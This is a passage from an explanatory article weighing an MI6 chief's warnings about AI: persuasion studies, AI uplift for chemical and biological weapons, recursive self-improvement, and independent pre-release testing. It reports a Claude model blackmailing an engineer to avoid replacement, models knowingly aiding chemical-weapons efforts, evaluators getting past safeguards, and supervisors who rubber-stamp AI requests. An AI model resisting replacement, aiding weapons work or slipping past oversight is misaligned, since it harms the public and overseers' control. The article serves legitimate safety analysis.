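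The war correspondent Alexander Kots, whom the state agencies had cited as their source, told Russian state television that the transcript was in Japanese because the leaker had been covering their tracks (Миронов, 2026, *Коц объяснил японский язык в опубликованной стенограмме Макрона и Бернема*). This would explain the choice of language but not the mistakes.

Peskov's remark suggests that the forgery was meant to keep European governments out of talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Meduza mentions another theory, that the Kremlin wanted to frighten Russians into accepting new restrictions. The forgery could serve both purposes. One Moscow newspaper told readers to get the bomb shelters ready because the "recording" had turned out to be genuine, although nobody had produced a recording.

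In *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain and France called the affair "a new low for the Kremlin". By then, Russia's defence ministry was accusing European leaders of planning to isolate Kaliningrad with drones by the start of 2027, and h.ua reported that Lithuania had strengthened its border guard there because of possible Russian provocations. Fact-checkers had exposed the fake within about a day, but this made little difference to officials who had decided to treat it as real.

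### Can AI tailor propaganda to each reader?

Everyone who read the forged transcript got the same text, whereas Metreweli forecast "personalised manipulation" at scale, as The Straits Times quoted her. Researchers have tested parts of that idea in controlled experiments.

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025), which AISI led. It involved nearly 77,000 British adults and covered 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, so the researchers could subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

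A typical setup moved people's opinions by 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the effect was 15.9 points, and about 26 among people who had initially disagreed. These effects are large compared with those of political advertisements, which often move opinion by a point or less. About a month later, participants who had talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

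Giving a model information about the participant made it less than one point more persuasive. Telling it to fill its answers with facts and evidence, or training it further for persuasion, worked much better but also made it less truthful. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate.

Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) found more support for Metreweli's wording in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their study, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When the model knew facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. Without those facts, it did not do clearly better than a human. But the sample was less than a fiftieth the size of the AISI-led study's and was split among many conditions, so the larger study is the better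 guide to how much personal data adds.

Neither study shows what a model could do with years of someone's private messages, which hold far more information than a short questionnaire. A conversation is also tailored in a sense, even if the model knows nothing about the person beforehand, because it can answer that person's objections. In the AISI-led study, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from the same model. If Metreweli meant this kind of tailoring, the evidence supports her.

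Voters in real elections seem harder to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for a candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. The model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters around 10 points. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

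All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. A Russian propagandist would first have to get a stranger to talk politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. Using AI to write more articles is easier, and there is evidence that it works. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with links to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers found them about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

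Conversations with AI can also correct false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which about 2,200 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. But the participants had agreed to a conversation in which they heard the other side, and few readers of a Moscow newspaper's bomb-shelter story would have had a reason to seek one out.

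## AI and access to chemical and biological weapons

Computer-based tests support Metreweli's claim that AI might speed access to chemical and biological weapons, but laboratory evidence is weaker. In the largest published trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than beginners with only the internet, although the models they used are now about 18 months old.

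### What the claim has to show

"Uplift" is researchers' term for the extra ability that AI gives a person at a harmful task. They measure it against what the person could do with existing tools, usually the internet. A model that repeats an alarming fact from an encyclopedia gives no uplift, because the person could have looked it up.

Uplift also depends on who is using the AI and what they lack. Making a weapon requires a sound plan, hands-on laboratory skill and materials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 10% chance of arriving at a sound plan, a 5% chance of managing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of getting the materials. The chance of all three is 1 in 2,000. If AI raises the chance of a sound plan to 90%, the overall chance rises ninefold, but only to about 1 in 220. A state laboratory may already have a 90% chance of a sound plan, so the same AI would save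 it time at most.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons and failed, despite having money and trained scientists. Sceptics see that failure as a sign that book knowledge is not enough. But a good adviser could be most helpful to a group that has equipment, some training and specific problems it can't solve.

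Few people want to cause mass death. Uplift studies can't show how many people would try, because their volunteers have no such intent.

### Tests on a screen

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some of the broadest results, drawn from two years of testing. It came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry. Models overtook experts with PhDs on the biology questions in 2024, and the best later scored up to 60% higher than the experts. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, so the models must have scored above 80%.

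AISI also tested whether non-experts could write a feasible plan for a virology procedure with the models' help. Their odds of success were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. AISI does not give the success rates, which rise by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the AI group's rate would have been about 54%, or 2.7 times as high.

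*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a gain of similar size. Across eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, some with a time limit of 13 hours, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But a commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were wrong with or without AI.

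The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence as mixed on how much AI helps people develop chemical or biological weapons. It cites an Anthropic study in which a model without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless stand-ins for the steps in making a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

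The best evidence on hands-on work comes from a trial by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks in the summer of 2025. Together the tasks modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

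Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

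When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners ten times as successful, but only weak evidence against a doubling. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial with so few finishers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected far more participants to finish, 27% with AI and 12% without.

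A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory on a routine exercise with bacteria. The pilot was based on the view that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge. Ten people are too few to measure how much AI helps with either.

### Why the results disagree

A written test usually supplies a clear question in an expert's words, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. This is hard even in tasks done on a screen. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than the beginners who were using them.

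Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than on a written test. Someone who gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time would average 90% on a test of those steps, but would complete all ten in a row only 35% of the time.

The beginners lacked practical skill, among other things. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show careful handling.

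But the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed one of the harder tasks for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor practical skills were the main obstacle. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was as high as 41%, not 21%.

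The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But participants could make that choice entirely on a computer, where AI ought to be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A new trial would therefore probably find more uplift, though how much is hard to guess.

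### The safeguards developers switched on

In 2025 three developers added protections against dangers they had not proved but could not rule out. OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "high capability" and called this a precaution. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any of its earlier models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

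By 2026 Anthropic's judgement had become firmer. One of its thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" it. Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". The two judgements are consistent because safeguards can keep most people from using a model's dangerous ability, and other obstacles can stop most of the rest.

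The main safeguard is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks a conversation as it happens and blocks dangerous answers. Anthropic also lists monitoring of conversations afterward, controls on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Exemptions are needed because a vaccine researcher may need the same answers as an attacker. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic's latest models have tighter limits on biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

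AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the work is getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get one model to answer requests about biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. AISI thinks a beginner would take far longer. The added difficulty should put off a casual user, but a determined group could keep trying, or download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

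Safeguards are also uneven. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly helped, in small ways, with efforts towards chemical weapons while operating a computer. Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones, so there is little public evidence on how much such help would matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialised AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguard.

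Some defences don't depend on the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders, which works even if the customer got advice from a model without safeguards. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both, so other governments have to deter it.

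### Is practical skill a reliable barrier?

Sceptics argue that equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain the real obstacles, and that tests of knowledge measure the wrong thing. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient. It also describes an experiment in which a drug-discovery model, run in reverse, generated designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. The experiment didn't require anyone to obtain the ingredients or to make and test the molecules, and a long list of candidates is of little use to someone who can't do those things.

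Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that lab inexperience is a weak defence. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that some misuse would require only foundational skills, which people can learn. The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI, far more than the organisers had expected. On the harder tasks, though, fewer people succeeded than the organisers had expected.

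The sceptics' case also depends on the models available at a particular time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that improving AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. The statement is a judgement and includes no new trial, but it is consistent with the trend in AISI's tests and the reanalysis of the trial.

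People who worry about these weapons also point to the size of the possible harm. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people were 1 in 10,000, such attacks would kill an average of 1,000 people a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. If AI made the attack 1.4 times as likely, the average would rise by 400. A government might therefore act on weak evidence. But it can't use this calculation to decide how much to spend, because nobody knows the real yearly chance, and the same models may save lives by speeding up work on vaccines.

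### Evidence the public can't see

Metreweli's statement that MI6 is tracking the risk rests entirely on secret evidence, as do some of AISI's claims. AISI says that in its internal studies, beginners with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not given the number of participants or said how people without AI did. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Until its December 2025 report, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so Metreweli may have seen more than the public has.

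Evidence of real attempts comes mostly from the companies that host the models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report includes five case studies in biology, and Anthropic responded to the cases by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards. Fox describes the users as researchers whose work could have aided weapons development. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

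The two descriptions differ mainly on intent, which is hard to prove from a conversation about research that also has peaceful uses. If Weber is right, the cases show that states' weapons developers want help from AI, but not that AI got them further than their own scientists could have.

Some of these gaps will be hard to close. Data on how states use AI is often classified. Testing how much a model helps with a real weapon, or publishing the results, could break national security laws or the treaties that ban such weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes and have to guess how well the results apply to real weapons.

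## Recursive self-improvement and human control

AI developers publish much more about how they use AI in their own research than governments publish about weapons, so Metreweli's statement that recursive self-improvement is "imminent" is easier to check. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and has probably sped up the company's research, but there is no public evidence of AI running the whole research cycle without people.

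### How AI can help build its successor

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

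At an AI company today, a researcher thinks of a possible improvement, such as a better way to choose training data. Engineers write code to try it on a small model, and the team studies the results and decides whether to keep it. Once the company has enough improvements, it trains a large model, which can take months, and then tests it. The process becomes a loop when the new model starts helping with the same steps for the next one.

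AI's role in this loop can vary a lot. A researcher who asks a model to write or correct code still chooses the experiment and interprets the result. If AI leads a project, a person might ask it to make training 5% cheaper, and the AI then plans the experiments, runs them and reports back for approval. If AI ran the whole cycle, it would also choose the goals, decide which results to use and train its own successor.

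Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from mid-2026, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. Burnham used the term in much the same way when he warned of systems that "could build themselves without human control". Lin explained Metreweli's remark more loosely, as AI helping to build better AI, which is already happening.

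### When the acceleration grows and when it dies out

Such a loop doesn't have to keep getting faster. Suppose AI first speeds up research by 10%, an invented figure. Researchers use the extra speed to build a better model, which speeds up research further. The outcome depends on how each gain compares with the one before.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | First three gains | Research speed after 5 rounds | Research speed after 10 rounds |
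|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 10%, 5%, 2.5% | 1.2 times the original | 1.2 times |
| The same | 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 times | 10%, 15%, 22.5% | 2.3 times | 12.3 times |

In the top row, research never gets more than 20% faster than it was at the start, no matter how many rounds follow. In the bottom row, research speed grows explosively, and the growth is even faster in calendar time because faster research also shortens each round.

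Gains can shrink because researchers use up the easy ideas, or because AI speeds up only part of the work. If a team spends half its time on coding and AI makes coding instant, the team still has the other half to do, so it works only twice as fast. Gains can grow if the next model is good enough to take over some of that other half. A company that has doubled its speed might be near its limit or about to go much faster, and a single measurement wouldn't show which.

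### Anthropic's own figures

According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The company also said its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier. In an October securities filing, it put Claude's share at over 90% in September and each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

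These figures are good evidence that engineers' jobs have changed, but the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. A model can write ten versions of a program where a person would have written one, and nine of them may be useless.

Anthropic came closer to measuring research itself in a September post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may misjudge who supplied the important idea. The work Claude led may also have been easier than the rest. The increase is more convincing than the 26% figure itself, because a consistent bias in the ratings would have affected both months.

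Asking the staff is not obviously better. METR (2025), a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers used AI tools from early 2025. They thought the tools were making them faster, but they took 19% longer with them. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge their speed. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, partly because of the small sample and the way the company had framed the questions.

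### An outside estimate

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. It then compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with their rate of improvement in the 19 months before.

The comparison used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's score was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The Anthropic figure may be higher because the company's earlier scores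 were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Taken literally, this means that without AI, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate rather than 1.9 times.

This effect is big, but tiny compared with the 45-fold increase in code. Most of the extra code evidently does not lead to better models, so something other than writing code must now be limiting research. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). AI may be starting to speed up the other steps in research too.

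Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim was narrower, concerning well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. Progress on messier work may be slower.

Trust is also a problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry and the timing, two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

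Anthropic's earlier statements are some evidence against the suspicion that it was exaggerating for investors. In a public report in August, it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic admitted in a private version of the report that the speedup might already have exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

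The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company reaches it if its models are improving at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its share filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

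### AISI's warning and the meaning of "imminent"

AISI gave Burnham its own view in a letter, which he asked it to publish. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Josh Self's *Burnham* (2026), an article for Politics.co.uk.

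Their warning compares the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of people's ability to control AI. METR measured only the first. No comparable index exists for control, so AISI's conclusion is an expert judgement. Hubinger of Anthropic, who shares the worry, put the chance that AI could kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, as Lin reported. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and aligning it means getting it to do what people intend.)

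De Zoete and Burnikell also warned that clear evidence of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it was under way. That is a fair reason to prepare early, but it makes the warning hard to refute, because a lack of evidence is consistent with both safety and danger. Regular measurement would help, and a proposed US law, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST track these capabilities, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

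If Metreweli meant that AI would soon greatly speed up AI research, the evidence supports her, and "imminent" may even be too cautious. The evidence also gives some support to the view that AI could soon lead most of the research at a company like Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

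The argument that AI will soon run the whole cycle depends on extending such trends. The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is impressive, but the last quarter of the work may be much harder to automate than the first.

### Will the loop be fast?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he says he now expects it by 2030. He thinks that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and that automated research will then produce a great deal of progress in a single year.

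Patel changed his mind after watching AI improve in subjects with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. The results of AI research are also partly verifiable. A team can test whether a new method lowers a model's error rate, so an AI can try many methods and learn which ones work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to improve rapidly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

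Some of this disagreement arises because Patel is mostly describing research inside a few companies, while Kapoor and colleagues are mostly describing what happens when everyone else tries to use the results. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in its data centre while hospitals were still testing last year's model. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel himself rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and says models still lack basic learning abilities that would make them more productive.

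Slow adoption would give governments time to deal with lost jobs. It is less reassuring about control, because people could lose control of a system inside the company that built it, before hospitals or banks had bought it.

The main disagreement is over how much of AI research is open-ended. In open-ended work, someone has to decide which question is worth a month of expensive computing time, and may not know for a year whether the choice was good. METR's assessment can't settle this because it mostly measured well-defined tasks. In March, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a sudden takeoff. Lambert already expected a year or more of rapid progress, so a doubling of speed does not prove him wrong.

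The next year should be more informative. If Claude leads half of Anthropic's research but progress stays at about twice its old rate, Kapoor and colleagues will look right about the limits. If progress reaches three or four times the old rate without added computing power to explain it, Patel's forecast will be much harder to dismiss.

### A wait before the next model

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress, partly because it had become drastically faster since about the summer (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

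The main speed limit would be a waiting period. After training a model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and much longer later, before using it to help develop a more capable one. The company could use the time to test the model and improve its safeguards, while its staff and older models continued research.

With a 90-day wait, a company could build at most about four models a year in a chain where each model helps build the next. The wait would hardly matter if each generation took six months anyway. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the same rule would slow the chain to less than a sixth of its speed. The rule would therefore restrain a company most when AI is rapidly speeding up the development of new models, which is the situation that worries Amodei most.

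Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). This limit is much weaker, because a 14-day wait would still allow 26 models a year in such a chain. A company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals, which is a good argument for a law.

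Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even the legal version is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. If he is right, a 90-day wait gives them more time for tests but far too little to solve alignment.

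#### Should the clock start at public release?

Patel supports the wait but wants to change when it begins. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), he proposes requiring companies to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Companies could take time to add safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

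Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to use in building the next one. If a company's monitoring can't catch a user who is getting help with a biological weapon, he sees no reason to trust it to catch AI agents tampering with their successor's training. Unless companies are held to this standard, he also expects them to stop releasing their best models, because releases take a lot of work and may provoke governments. He cites a leaked investors' letter that put Anthropic's own use of Claude at about a third of the world total, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

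Patel's rule would let far more people see what the best models can do. But a model can be too dangerous to release for reasons that have little to do with research, as with the unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption. A company can trust a few employees not to attack banks with such a model, but a public release would depend on safeguards that stop every criminal who tries. The rule might therefore hold up a company for years. Patel would probably accept that delay, but governments that want the benefits of more capable AI might not.

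A calm public release would also be weaker evidence of safety than he hopes. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, backs the proposal but doubts that 90 days without trouble would be strong evidence that a model was safe to use for training its successor. Most customers ask for help with ordinary work, and few give a model thousands of computers and ask it to train another model.

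### What a human at the decision point needs

Metreweli asked developers to keep a human at the decision point as AI gains autonomy. That person has real control only if the system waits for their answer and they have enough time and information to judge the proposal and the authority to refuse it. An engineer who sees only an AI's summary of its own experiment is poorly placed to judge. Someone has to check the underlying results or get a second opinion from a source that did not help produce them.

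Reviewing code is difficult because there is so much of it, and officers who review targets face the same problem. Engineers can have AI check the code they have no time to read, but then they partly rely on AI to decide what deserves human attention.

Approval can become a formality even when supervisors have enough time to review each request. Suppose an AI research system makes 2,000 requests a week and two of them are bad. A supervisor who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time and will get more done than a careful colleague. Nobody would be able to tell from the approval record that the supervisor wasn't checking until one of the bad requests caused damage.

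Airports have a similar problem, because almost no bag contains a weapon. Some of their X-ray machines add fake images of weapons to the screen to keep staff alert and to measure how many they miss. An AI company could likewise mix known bad requests with the real ones, which would at least show whether its supervisors were paying attention.

A company could also ask people to approve only the more important decisions, such as giving a system access to new computers, starting a large training run or letting a new model work on its successor. Amodei's waiting period would give people weeks to consider that last decision. For smaller steps, people would set limits in advance and stop the system if something went wrong. Burnham's principle of human control seems to allow this, since under it people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Metreweli's wording is stricter if it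 means a person must approve each action first.

Human intervention works only if the system complies. In a 2025 test set at a fictional company, Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 discover that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs, Lin writes, the model threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave blackmail as a last resort, so the result is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. But it is a reason to test how a model responds to being overruled before giving it work that people may need to stop.

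## Independent testing of models before release

Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, as Lin reported. The leading American developers already do this for some models. But they usually choose the testers and decide how long the testers have and how much they see, and few laws require a company to allow independent testing.

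### A test from start to finish

A test begins with an access agreement, which sets out what the tester will see, what it must keep secret and who may publish the results. The developer then supplies a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from late in its training. The checkpoint may differ from the model that customers get, because developers often keep making changes until shortly before release.

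The tester has to measure the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still have a dangerous skill, so the tester needs a version that doesn't refuse. The tester also tries to get past the safeguards on a version with all of them turned on, to find out what a member of the public could get from the model.

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation access to its new flagship model for pre-release testing on Monday 26 October. SecureBio received one version without the classifiers that block dangerous biological answers, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full set. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

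SecureBio reported a problem after four days. In one of its tests, SecureBio asks a model to help get past the screening that DNA companies use to catch dangerous orders. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused all these requests, but the new one refused only 2.1%. On 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request.

The full set of protections had blocked these requests throughout, so the fault would not have immediately exposed the public. But attackers sometimes trick classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals are needed as a backup.

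SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The test took 18 days. It worked well because the fault was specific and easy to measure, and OpenAI could repair it within a week. If SecureBio had found a fault on 13 November that required months of retraining, OpenAI would have had to choose between postponing the launch and releasing the model anyway. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, when customers had been using the model for two weeks.

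### What more time and deeper access add

METR (2026) had less to work with when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic before the model's release. It could use the model for 10 business days and read the reasoning the model writes before answering. METR ran a few tests of its own, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outsider can check whether such evidence supports the company's conclusion but can't easily tell what the company left out.

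More time mainly helps testers find rare behaviour and investigate surprises. A tester who finds something odd on the ninth day of a ten-day test can report it but doesn't have time to investigate it. Deeper access lets testers ask other questions, such as why a model lied. Its answers alone can be enough to establish that it lied, but its written reasoning may show why, and the training records may show whether the company had accidentally rewarded lying.

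Reviewers' right to publish matters even if a company never uses its veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might work against it. The reviewers had only the internal version of that assessment, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change. But the public might not hear of a review that a company vetoed. If a company commissioned ten reviews and blocked the three most critical, the other seven could all be honest and still give readers too favourable a picture.

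#### METR inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six researchers were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. According to Lin, their access is comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can make it withhold certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of how the models are built.

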